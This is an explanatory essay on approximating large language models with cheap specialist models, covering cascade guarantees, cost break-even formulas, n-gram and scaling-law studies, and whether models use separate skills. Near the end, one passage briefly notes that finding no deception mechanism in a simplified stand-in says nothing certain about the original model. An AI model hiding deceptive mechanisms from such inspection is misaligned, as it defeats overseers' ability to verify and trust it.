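The test in step 3 works like a series of bets. For T = 90% and δ = 10%, a simple version starts with one dollar, multiplies it by 1.1 whenever the models agree and multiplies it by 0.1 whenever they disagree. If the true agreement is exactly 90%, the average multiplier is

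0.9 × 1.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 1,

so the money does not grow on average, and it shrinks if agreement is lower. The probability that it ever reaches $10 is then at most 10%. If it does reach $10, the developer can conclude with 90% confidence that agreement is above 90%. This takes 25 agreements in a row, or 49 agreements if there is one disagreement. Hoeffding's inequality would require 116 agreements in a row. The exact binomial limit would require only 22, but the developer would have to fix the sample size in advance, whereas the betting test remains valid if one checks the result after every record. The real method also adjusts the size of the bets as it goes.

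Zeighami and colleagues used GPT-4o as the teacher and GPT-4o-mini as the specialist on four sets of 855 to 1,000 texts. SUPG, the earlier method in the table, relies on a normal approximation. The BARGAIN figures are for a version with a separate threshold for each answer.

| Question | Teacher calls avoided, SUPG | Teacher calls avoided, BARGAIN |
|---|---|---|
| Does a game review compare the game with another? | 3.2% | 36.7% |
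| Does a court opinion reverse a lower court? | 24.4% | 58.6% |
| Does a film character act on false information? | 1.5% | 11.1% |
| Did a Wikipedia discussion lead to a reverted edit? | 4.4% | 42.9% |

BARGAIN avoided at least about 99% of teacher calls on three other datasets, but these results are less impressive than they look because at most 2% of the records had a positive label. Answering "no" every time would have been right on at least 98% of them.

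In a separate test, Zeighami and colleagues altered some labels to make the task difficult for SUPG, which then missed its target in over 75% of runs, when it was supposed to miss in at most 10%. The guarantee for their own method, BARGAIN, applies only to the collection it samples from, not to records that arrive later.

### Savings promised and achieved

Hou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Cascadeability and the Realization Gap*, compared four systems of this kind, including BARGAIN, on ten collections of documents. Each system had to answer one yes-or-no question about every document and match the teacher at least 95% of the time, with a failure probability of 5%. The specialist settled documents with very low scores as "no" and those with very high scores as "yes", and the teacher handled the rest. These are averages with Qwen 3.6 27B as the teacher:

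| System | Specialist | Teacher calls avoided | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOTUS | Small language model | 83% | 982 of 1,000 |
| Task Cascade | Small language model, often with simpler questions | 79% | 8 of 10 |
| ScaleDoc | Small network on embeddings | 51% | 850 of 1,000 |
| BARGAIN | Small language model | 49% | 988 of 1,000 |

The averages hide some failures. LOTUS met the target in only 87 of 100 runs on legal contracts, and ScaleDoc in 57.

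To find out why a system saves little, Hou and colleagues computed the share of teacher calls it could have avoided with the best possible thresholds. This calculation requires all the teacher's answers. They call this share *cascadeability*. The *realization gap* is the difference between cascadeability and the share of calls the system actually avoided. LOTUS and BARGAIN had almost the same cascadeability on every collection, so BARGAIN's lower savings came from how it set its thresholds.

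BARGAIN was stricter than necessary. Its answers matched the teacher's 98.6% of the time on average, when 95% would have been enough. This is partly because it requires 95% agreement on the covered documents alone. If half the documents go to the teacher, 90% agreement on the other half gives 95% overall. The researchers had also adapted BARGAIN to use symmetric thresholds for "yes" and "no", which may have reduced its savings further.

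Cascadeability depended heavily on how certain the teacher was. The systems could have avoided over 95% of the calls on collections of documents where the teacher was most confident, but less than 35% where it was least confident. Inputs that are hard for the specialist therefore tend to be hard for the teacher too.

Avoiding teacher calls does not always save money, because the specialist has to process every document, including the ones it defers. In this study, the small Qwen model cost $0.08 per million input tokens and the teacher $0.29, so running the small model on every document cost about 28% as much as running the teacher on them all. On the legal contracts, BARGAIN avoided only 11% of the teacher calls, so at those input prices it would cost roughly 28% + 89% = 117% as much as using the teacher alone.

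Task Cascade had the largest difference between promised and achieved savings. Its specialist can answer easier questions first, such as whether a court opinion mentions a lower court at all, and can read only the most relevant part of the document. *Task Cascades for Efficient Unstructured Data Processing* (Shankar, Zeighami and Parameswaran, 2026) reported that this cut document-processing costs by 86.2% compared with the teacher alone and, at production scale, cut total cost by 36% compared with ordinary cascades. But Hou and colleagues found that it cost 2.9 to 12.3 times as much as running the teacher on every document and took 8.9 to 93.1 times as long.

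These results are compatible. Most of the cost in the later study came from setting up the system, during which a language model invents and tests many simpler questions. A single question took between 1.6 and 40.1 hours. The collections contained 489 to 90,000 documents, perhaps too few for the savings to outweigh the setup. Shankar and colleagues also used a specialist about 17 times cheaper than its teacher, so each avoided call saved a larger share of the cost than with the Qwen models.

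ScaleDoc avoided far fewer teacher calls than LOTUS, but its specialist is so cheap that ScaleDoc's total token costs were lower than those of the teacher alone on all ten collections. It reduced total time on only three of them, largely because preprocessing added time.

### Deferring the whole task

A system can also choose between the specialist and the teacher once for the whole task instead of for each input. *100x Cost & Latency Reduction* (Chung, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach in Google's databases, where users can filter a table with a question such as whether each review is positive. The database runs a language model on a small sample of rows and trains a logistic regression on their embeddings. If the regression's performance on the sample is close enough to the language model's, for example within 10 percentage points, the regression answers for the rest of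 the table. Otherwise the language model does. A failed attempt wastes little because the answers for the sampled rows are still useful.

The savings, compared with running Gemini 2.5 Flash on every row, depended on the size of the table and on whether the embeddings already existed:

| Rows | Cost reduction, embeddings already exist | Cost reduction, embeddings made for this query |
|---|---|---|
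| 10,000 | 9 times | 2 times |
| 100,000 | 81 times | 2.5 times |
| 1,000,000 | 422 times | 2.5 times |
| 10,000,000 | 728 times | 2.5 times |

Making an embedding costs roughly a third as much as calling the language model, so a database that needs new embeddings can save at most about two thirds of the cost. The headline figure applies only when the embeddings already exist or are needed for other purposes.

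Chung and colleagues measure quality by each model's F1 score against the true labels. The specialist's score was 90% to 116% of the language model's, but this ratio does not measure fidelity. On one set of Amazon reviews, the specialist scored 0.860 and the language model 0.739, so they must have disagreed on many reviews. On a question about anxiety or stress, the ratio was 93%, but both models did badly: the specialist scored 0.214 and the language model 0.230.

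The method fails when one answer is very rare. In a search task with about one relevant document per query, a random sample contained almost no positive examples. The specialist's ranking score was 0.01, compared with 0.51 for the language model. An existing ranking model scored 0.75 and cost far less than training a specialist.

### When a specialist pays for itself

Let F be the cost of setting up the specialist, c_T the cost of a teacher call, c_S the cost of running the specialist once, and d the share of inputs that it defers. Using the teacher for N queries costs N·c_T. The hybrid costs

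F + N·(c_S + d·c_T),

because the specialist runs on every input and the teacher on a share d. The two costs are equal at

N* = F / ((1 − d)·c_T − c_S).

The specialist pays for itself only if the denominator is positive, which requires its coverage, 1 − d, to exceed c_S/c_T. BARGAIN failed this condition on the legal contracts.

Rida estimates that Banking77 costs $2.60 per 1,000 teacher calls, so c_T is $0.0026. At the 95% target, d is 0.168. If setting up the specialist takes $500 of an engineer's time and c_S is close to zero, then

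N* = 500 / (0.832 × 0.0026) ≈ 231,000 queries.

At 10,000 queries a day, this takes 23 days. After that the company saves about $22 a day, or $7,900 a year.

Chung and colleagues' database figures fit the same formula. When the embeddings already exist, all four cost reductions match a set-up cost of about 1,100 teacher calls and a cost per row of about 1/800 of a teacher call. The specialist therefore becomes cheaper than calling the teacher on every row after about 1,100 rows, and the cost reduction cannot exceed a factor of about 800, however large the table is.

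A specialist also needs maintenance, meaning regular checks and occasional retraining, because its inputs and its teacher can change. Checking is cheap in this example, since running the teacher on 1,000 covered questions a month costs $2.60. Hou and colleagues point out that a change in the distribution of the specialist's scores is visible without any teacher calls, so it can serve as an early warning. An engineer's time costs much more. If retraining takes $100 of it each month, the break-even point changes as follows:

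| Situation | Queries to break even | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 queries a day, no maintenance | 231,000 | 23 days |
| 10,000 queries a day, with maintenance | 275,000 | 27 days |
| 10,000 queries a day, no maintenance, set-up cost of $10,000 | 4.6 million | 15 months |
| 1,000 queries a day, with maintenance | Never | |

In the last case, the specialist saves $65 a month in teacher calls and costs $102.60 to maintain.

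The formula also leaves out the cost of disagreements. On Banking77, the hybrid disagrees with the teacher on about 3.4% of all questions (0.832 × 0.041) and saves 0.22 cents per question. If disagreements cost the company more than about 6 cents each on average, they cancel the saving. But the hybrid was as accurate as the teacher on the test questions, so its disagreements did not make the answers worse overall. They would be costly mainly for someone who needs the teacher's exact behaviour.

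### Falling teacher prices

The calculation so far assumes that the teacher's price stays the same. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), a report from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47% per quarter since 2023, or a factor of 13 per year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) explains that the estimate tracks the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks. For example, scoring 75% on PhD-level science questions cost about $0.30 per question with OpenAI's o3 in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached about the same score for $0.0004, according to *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026).

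If a company would otherwise keep switching to the cheapest adequate teacher, the money that a specialist saves per query shrinks as fast as the teacher's price. Suppose the price falls smoothly by a factor of 13 per year and c_S is negligible. If S is what the specialist would save in a year at today's price, its total saving after t years is

S · (1 − 13⁻ᵗ) / ln 13.

However long the specialist stays in service, its total saving can never exceed S/ln 13, or about 0.39·S. For Banking77 at 10,000 queries a day, S is $7,900, so the limit is about $3,100. The specialist still recovers a set-up cost of $500 in 25 days, compared with 23 at constant prices, but it never recovers $10,000. Below about 1,600 queries a day, it never recovers even $500, though at constant prices 1,000 queries a day would be enough to do so in under eight months.

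This is probably too pessimistic for many companies. The five benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games such as chess, and the price of sorting bank customers' questions may fall at a different rate. The lowest of the earlier estimates in *The Price of Progress*, about 3-fold a year, is for a single mathematics benchmark. If prices fell 3-fold a year, the Banking77 specialist could save up to $7,200. A company also benefits from falling prices only if it changes teachers, and it has to test each new one. If it wants the specialist to match the new teacher, it has to recheck the specialist and perhaps retrain it.

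Cheaper teachers matter least when the volume is very large. *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (2026) describes a system that estimates how common certain kinds of content are on an online platform. A language model labels about a million items a day, and a cheaper model extends the measurement to billions of daily views. According to the paper, the cheaper model should become less important for measuring overall totals as language models get cheaper to run.

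## How much of a model's behaviour is simple

Falling prices change what a specialist is worth, but a small specialist is possible only where the teacher's behaviour is simple enough. A three-node decision tree could balance a pole on a cart. However, TRACER did not deploy any of its simple classifiers for judging whether one sentence follows from another. How much of a large model's behaviour a small function could reproduce depends first on what we count as simple.

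### The least cost at a given tolerance

Take a teacher f, a region D and a tolerance ε, which is the highest disagreement rate we are willing to accept. We also need a language L, meaning a set of allowed functions with a cost for each, such as decision trees and their number of leaves. Then we can define

C(ε) = the lowest cost of any g in L with Pr[g(x) ≠ f(x)] ≤ ε, for x drawn from D.

A function that meets a strict tolerance also meets a looser one, so C(ε) never rises as ε grows. The answer is a curve, and a single result such as "95% agreement with 1,000 parameters" gives only one point on or above it.

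The toy teacher, ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1), has seven symbols. If an error above 0.1 counts as disagreement and x is spread evenly over the region, some shorter formulas compare with it as follows:

| Formula | Symbols | Disagreement on [0, 2] | Disagreement on [0, 1] |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 45% | 0% |
| 1.1x | 3 | 39% | 0% |
| x + ReLU(x − 1) | 6 | 0% | 0% |

A single symbol is enough for any tolerance on [0, 1], but on [0, 2] it is enough only if 45% disagreement is acceptable. The last formula is one symbol shorter because x is never negative in this region, so the first ReLU has no effect.

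The language can matter even more than the region. Suppose the teacher computes the parity of 16 random bits. As a formula, this takes 16 variables and 15 "exclusive or" operations, or 31 symbols. Now consider a decision tree that asks about one bit at a time. If it reaches an answer without asking about all 16 bits, it is wrong on half of those inputs, because changing the missing bit changes the parity. To keep disagreement at or below ε, the tree therefore needs at least

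(1 − 2ε) × 2¹⁶ leaves.

Even at a tolerance of 10%, that is about 52,000 leaves.

Computing C(ε) for a real network is usually infeasible. Koch and colleagues proved that finding the smallest tree is NP-hard even with a complete description of the function. A successful fit gives an upper limit on C(ε), but a lower limit requires a mathematical argument like the one for parity, and such arguments are rarely available for trained networks.

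### Predicting the next token with short rules

For language models, one way to look for simple behaviour is to compare their predictions with counts of short sequences in the training data. These sequences are called n-grams, where n is the number of tokens. Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, used rules that look at up to seven preceding tokens. A rule can keep each token, ignore it or replace it with a wildcard that matches anything. It then predicts the next token t from the resulting pattern α:

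R(t) = (times α is followed by t) / (times α is followed by any token).

In one children's story, the text so far ended with "Roxy loved to". The closest rule matched a full stop, then any token, then "loved to", and its most likely next word was "play". The model also predicted "play", although the story continued with "climb".

The main experiment used a model with 160 million parameters and TinyStories, a set of simple stories written by GPT-4. Nguyen tested about 22,000 predictions from 100 stories that the model had not trained on. The table shows how often a rule had the same top choice as the model:

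| Most tokens of context | Closest rule for each prediction | One fixed rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| 3 | 55.0% | 48.7% |
| 5 | 69.6% | 54.6% |
| 7 | 78.9% | 56.7% |

The fixed rule always uses the longest run of preceding tokens, up to the limit, that occurs in the training data. On Wikipedia, the closest of the rules with up to seven tokens matched the top choice of a 1.4-billion-parameter model 67.7% of the time, while the fixed rule matched it 43.9% of the time.

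The figures of 79% and 68% are easy to misread, because Nguyen selected the rule for each prediction by comparing hundreds of rules with the model's own probabilities, which requires running the model first. A specialist would have to select the rule from the context alone, and that could take a lot of computation. With enough rules, selection alone can even produce perfect agreement. For example, if every token in the vocabulary had a rule that always predicted it, one of those rules would match the model's prediction every time.

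Nguyen's rules do contain more information than that. As the context grew from one token to seven, the average distance between the model's probabilities and those of the closest rule fell from 0.74 to 0.27. This distance is the share of probability that would have to move between tokens to make the two distributions equal. So even the closest rule put about a quarter of its probability on the wrong tokens, and the fixed rule put almost half there. Nguyen presents the rules as descriptions of individual predictions, not as an explanation of how the model makes them.

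The rules may also need a lot of storage, even though looking up a count takes very little arithmetic. TinyStories has 480 million tokens, so it can contain hundreds of millions of different sequences at each of the longer lengths, while the model has only 160 million parameters. Measured by storage, the network may be simpler than the rules.

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (October 2025) avoided the selection problem in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* by using one fixed formula for each model. They studied 1,418 checkpoints (copies saved during training) from models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. For each checkpoint, they approximated the log probability the model gave the actual next word with a weighted sum of three quantities: the word's overall frequency, its probability given the preceding four words, and its similarity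 in meaning to the context.

Early in training, the weight on word frequency rose sharply, and at its peak the formula explained 86% to 98% of the variance, depending on the model. The weight on frequency then fell while the weight on the preceding four words rose, before the weights levelled off. The share of variance explained also fell, most in the largest models, but it never dropped below 50% after the first steps of training.

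A formula that explains half of the variance still has a typical error 71% as large as it would be from always guessing the average. The score also covers only the probability of the actual next word, so it does not show how often the formula would choose the same word as the model. What the formula misses may be especially valuable, because Michaelov and colleagues note that the largest models began to outperform smaller ones on standard benchmarks during the last phase, when the formula fitted them worst.

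Other evidence suggests that larger models depend less on short sequences. In *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026), the correlation between models' predictions and scores based on five-token sequences fell from 0.57 at 70 million parameters to 0.44 at 2.8 billion. But Nguyen found almost the same agreement at 160 million parameters (79.6%) as at 1.4 billion (79.3%) after one pass through TinyStories. Selecting a new rule for each prediction could hide such a change, because a larger model's predictions can match different rules from a smaller model's. TinyStories may also be too easy to show the difference.

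### Share of use and share of abilities

All these percentages are averages over text, so common patterns dominate them. Suppose a model can do a million different tasks, and the k-th most common has a frequency proportional to 1/k. The sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n is 7.49 for n = 1,000 and 14.39 for n = 1,000,000. The commonest 1,000 tasks therefore make up 7.49/14.39, or 52%, of all use:

| Commonest tasks covered | Share of tasks | Share of use |
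|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 52% |
| 100,000 | 10% | 84% |
| 866,000 | 87% | 99% |

A company could replace half of its calls to the model with 1,000 specialists and still need the model for 99.9% of the tasks. If each task needed its own specialist and all specialists cost the same, reducing the share of calls that still go to the model from 48% to 16% would multiply the total cost of the specialists by 100, and reducing it to 1% would multiply that cost by 866.

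Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that language models have a structure like this. It would explain why a model's average loss (its prediction error) falls smoothly as the model grows, while particular abilities can appear suddenly. They assume that models learn separate skills or pieces of knowledge, called quanta, each of which is either learned or not. They also assume that models learn the most useful quanta first, and that the k-th quantum is useful with a frequency proportional to 1/k^(1+α), which is a power law.

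If each missing skill adds the same error whenever it would have been useful, a model with the first n skills has an excess loss proportional to

Σₖ₌ₙ₊₁^∞ 1/k^(1+α) ≈ n^(−α)/α.

If every skill also takes up the same number of parameters, a model with N parameters has an excess loss proportional to N^(−α), which is the kind of power law researchers observe. Michaud and colleagues measured α at about 0.083 for the Pythia language models, so the frequency of the kth most common skill should be proportional to 1/k^1.083. On these assumptions, halving the excess loss takes about 4,200 times as many skills. If the number of skills is unlimited, the 1,000 most common account for about 46% of use and the million most common for about 70%.

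They first tested the model on an artificial task with 500 subtasks, each computing the parity of three bits. The subtasks' frequencies followed a power law. Networks learned individual subtasks fairly suddenly, roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss fell smoothly.

The evidence from real text is weaker. Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 tokens that a small Pythia model predicted well and grouped the tokens that would change the weights in similar ways during training. Many groups matched a recognizable skill, such as continuing a numbered sequence. Group sizes fell with an exponent of about 1.24 instead of the expected 1.08, but the researchers put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more. For most tokens, predictions improved at several model sizes, which suggests that most predictions depend on several skills at once. If so, most predictions cannot be assigned to a single task, unlike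 in the example with a million tasks.

*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) extends the quantization model to predict how loss depends jointly on model size and the amount of unique training text. But *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quantization model usually underestimates how quickly loss falls with more training steps. The quantization model also predicts no steady power-law improvement with size when frequencies are exactly proportional to 1/k. This contradicts observation, so the 1/k example should not be taken as a measurement of real models.

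A smooth power law is not in itself evidence for separate skills. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) use two properties of text to predict how loss falls as the amount of data grows. The properties are how quickly the correlation between tokens weakens with distance and how quickly a longer context reduces uncertainty about the next token. They assume no separate skills, and their formula, which has no adjustable parameters, closely matched results for two types of model on two datasets.

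### A good fit and the mechanism behind it

As the toy teacher showed, a formula can match a network's outputs and still describe a different computation. Planetary orbits are a more realistic example. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted positions in new systems with an R² above 0.9999. The training data was generated using Newton's laws, so a short simulation of those laws, given the right masses and starting conditions, would be a specialist that matches the transformer almost perfectly.

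To find out whether the transformer had learned anything like Newton's laws, the researchers trained it further to output the gravitational force on each planet. They used PySR to fit formulas to these outputs, with the two masses and the distance as variables. PySR found a different law for each of five samples of solar systems. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. When they repeated the procedure with a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, PySR recovered Newton's law every time.

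These formulas describe the transformer after its extra training on forces, so they do not directly show how it predicted orbits. But they suggest that it had not learned a single law of gravity that it could apply to a related task.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the problem to the way Vafa and colleagues had represented positions. Each coordinate fell into one of 7,000 bins, and the transformer had to learn from data which bins were next to each other. In a simpler version of the task, Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates and added noise to the inputs during training. They then varied how many past positions the transformer could use, and tested how well linear probes could read two kinds of quantity from its activations:

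| Past positions available | Gravitational force (R²) | Shape of the ellipse (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

With two positions, the transformer apparently calculated forces, as Newton did. With 100, it apparently fitted an ellipse to the whole path, as Kepler did, and this gave more accurate predictions. The same short simulation would be a good specialist for both transformers, although their internal calculations seem to differ. (Probes give only indirect evidence of what each transformer uses.)

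*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) describes experiments with transformers trained to handle balanced brackets and complete code. The researchers simplified the models' internal representations, for example by keeping only a few dimensions. The simplified versions matched the originals well on familiar kinds of data but less well on new kinds. Sometimes the simplified version failed on new inputs that the original handled correctly, though sometimes it did better than the original.

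This also limits what a specialist can show about safety. *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives the example of researchers who search a simpler stand-in for a model and find no mechanism for deception. They can conclude only that they found no such mechanism in the stand-in. Evidence about the teacher has to come from its own weights, as in the compact proofs of Gross and colleagues.

### When no small fit turns up

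A failed fit is weak evidence of complexity, because the search may have missed a small function. Stanton and colleagues trained some students with the same design as their teachers, and Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark trained some networks on the composite parity task alone. In both cases a solution existed, but training did not find it.

A simple behaviour can also look complicated because the developer chose the wrong language to describe it. A developer who tries only decision trees will find 16-bit parity extremely complicated, although a short program can compute it. Similarly, TRACER's refusal shows only that its simple classifiers could not reach the target with the available embeddings and examples. A small network that reads both sentences together might still reach it.

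A failed search for a small specialist is more informative the more thorough the search was. If several kinds of function fail, even with plenty of data and different starting points, then probably either no small specialist of those kinds exists or it is too hard to find. A developer has no specialist to use in either case, but the difference matters to someone studying the teacher, because only the first would mean that no small function of those kinds can reproduce the teacher's behaviour.

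### From simple regions to the whole

Even if every region had a small specialist, the whole model could still be complicated. Any function is simple on a small enough region, because a constant matches it on a single input. Suppose a teacher answers yes or no to each of the 2²⁰ (about a million) strings of 20 bits. We could match it with one constant per string, but we would then have to store about a million answers.

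Most such functions have no description much shorter than the full list of their answers. Of the 2^(2²⁰) possible functions, fewer than one in a thousand can have a description at least 10 bits shorter than that list, because there are too few short descriptions. A collection of specialists also needs a selector to decide which one handles each input. The selector can be complex even when the specialists are simple, as in Nguyen's experiment.

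Small errors can also build up when specialists replace successive parts of one network. When Tan and colleagues replaced seven MLPs in a language model with formulas, perplexity rose more than 14 times as much as when they replaced one, partly because they replaced the least important MLPs first.

The whole can also be simpler than all its specialists added together. There are 810,000 ways to multiply one three-digit number by another. A separate specialist for each would amount to a table of 810,000 answers, but long multiplication covers them all with a few rules. The combined size of the specialists and the selector is an upper limit on the size of the whole, but it can be far above the true size when regions share a method.

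### Complexity hidden in an encoder

Some specialists look simple only because their parameter count leaves out a large component. TRACER sorts bank customers' questions into 77 types. A logistic regression that does this from an embedding of 1,024 numbers needs about 79,000 parameters (77 × 1,025). But another neural network, the encoder, has to compute the embedding from the text, and encoders of this kind commonly have hundreds of millions of parameters.

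The encoder can do most of the computation needed to classify a sentence. It may place "How do I activate my card?" close to "My new card isn't switched on yet", although the two sentences share few words. The classifier then only has to draw a boundary around that part of the embedding space. Its success shows that the encoder has made the task easy, but the full computation from text to answer may still be complex.

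The same applies to Program-as-Weights, where each function is a small addition to a much larger interpreter. If the language already includes the encoder or interpreter, C(ε) measures only what the task needs in addition to it. This can be the right measure of expense when many specialists share one encoder, or when a database already stores the embeddings. In the database system of Chung and colleagues, the specialist's cost advantage was far smaller when the system had to compute the embeddings. A measure of how simple the behaviour is should count the encoder in full.

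### Separate skills or one general algorithm

How small specialists can become depends partly on why large models are good at so many things. Michaud and colleagues discuss two possibilities in their 2025 paper on narrow AI. A model's generality may come from a large and varied collection of circuits, each for a particular kind of task. If so, transferring only the relevant circuits should in principle be enough to make a competent specialist. Or intelligence may come from a single algorithm that the model applies to everything, in which case a specialist as strong as the general model could be hard to make.

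The two views lead to different expectations about cost:

| | Many separate skills | One general algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowing a demanding region | The specialist keeps getting smaller | It stops shrinking once little but the algorithm is left |
| Adding a second demanding region | The cost is about the sum of two specialists | The second region adds little |
| Removing everything one task does not need | Most other abilities disappear | Many other abilities remain |

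Easy regions don't help decide between the views, because even a model with a powerful general algorithm could predict "play" after "loved to", and a table of counts would match it there. If the general view is right, C(ε) could be low at loose tolerances, where short rules are enough, and rise steeply at tighter tolerances, where the specialist has to match the teacher on inputs that require the algorithm.

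The orbit experiments of Vafa and colleagues support the view that models learn separate skills, at least for the models they tested. They also trained models on moves from the board game Othello, then trained them further to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed boards often contained errors, but frequently had the same legal next moves as the true board. The models had apparently learned enough to predict legal moves without learning a complete representation of the game. But these models were trained on one narrow kind of data, and a model trained on many kinds may be more likely to learn something general.

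Other evidence suggests a view between these two, in which skills are distinct but build on each other. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026; a different Liu from the orbit experiments) tested nine language models, ranging from 410 million to 13 billion parameters, at many points in training. The tests covered 53 simple tasks, such as turning "run" into "running" or putting a word in capitals, and 38 composite tasks that chained simple ones together, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". The models learned the tasks in similar orders, with an average rank correlation of 0.81 between pairs of models, and usually learned composite tasks after their components.

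Liu and colleagues also predicted how a model's accuracy on a composite task would rise during training, without testing it on that task. They used the learning curves of other tasks with similar internal representations, and their predictions explained 68% to 84% of the variance, depending on the model. This suggests that a model uses some of the same internal components for related tasks. If so, a specialist for one composite task would need several components, but a specialist for a related task could reuse some of them.

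The order of learning is weaker evidence than it may seem. A composite task is harder than its parts, so a model would probably reach a fixed accuracy on it later even if it learned the task separately from them. The order was also consistent only when "learned" meant reaching a fixed accuracy, not when it meant reaching a fixed share of the model's own best score.

Pruning does not settle the question either. In the Python experiment, random pruning worked as well as targeted pruning after retraining. We would expect this result if all tasks used the same algorithm, but also if separate skills were spread over the same neurons.

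A more direct test would compare the smallest specialists for two demanding regions with the smallest specialist that covers both. If the joint specialist is about as large as the other two combined, the regions probably depend on separate skills, and if it is only slightly larger than one of them, the regions probably share a method. None of these studies made that comparison. A small joint specialist would be fairly strong evidence of a shared method, but a large one could mean that training had missed a smaller solution.
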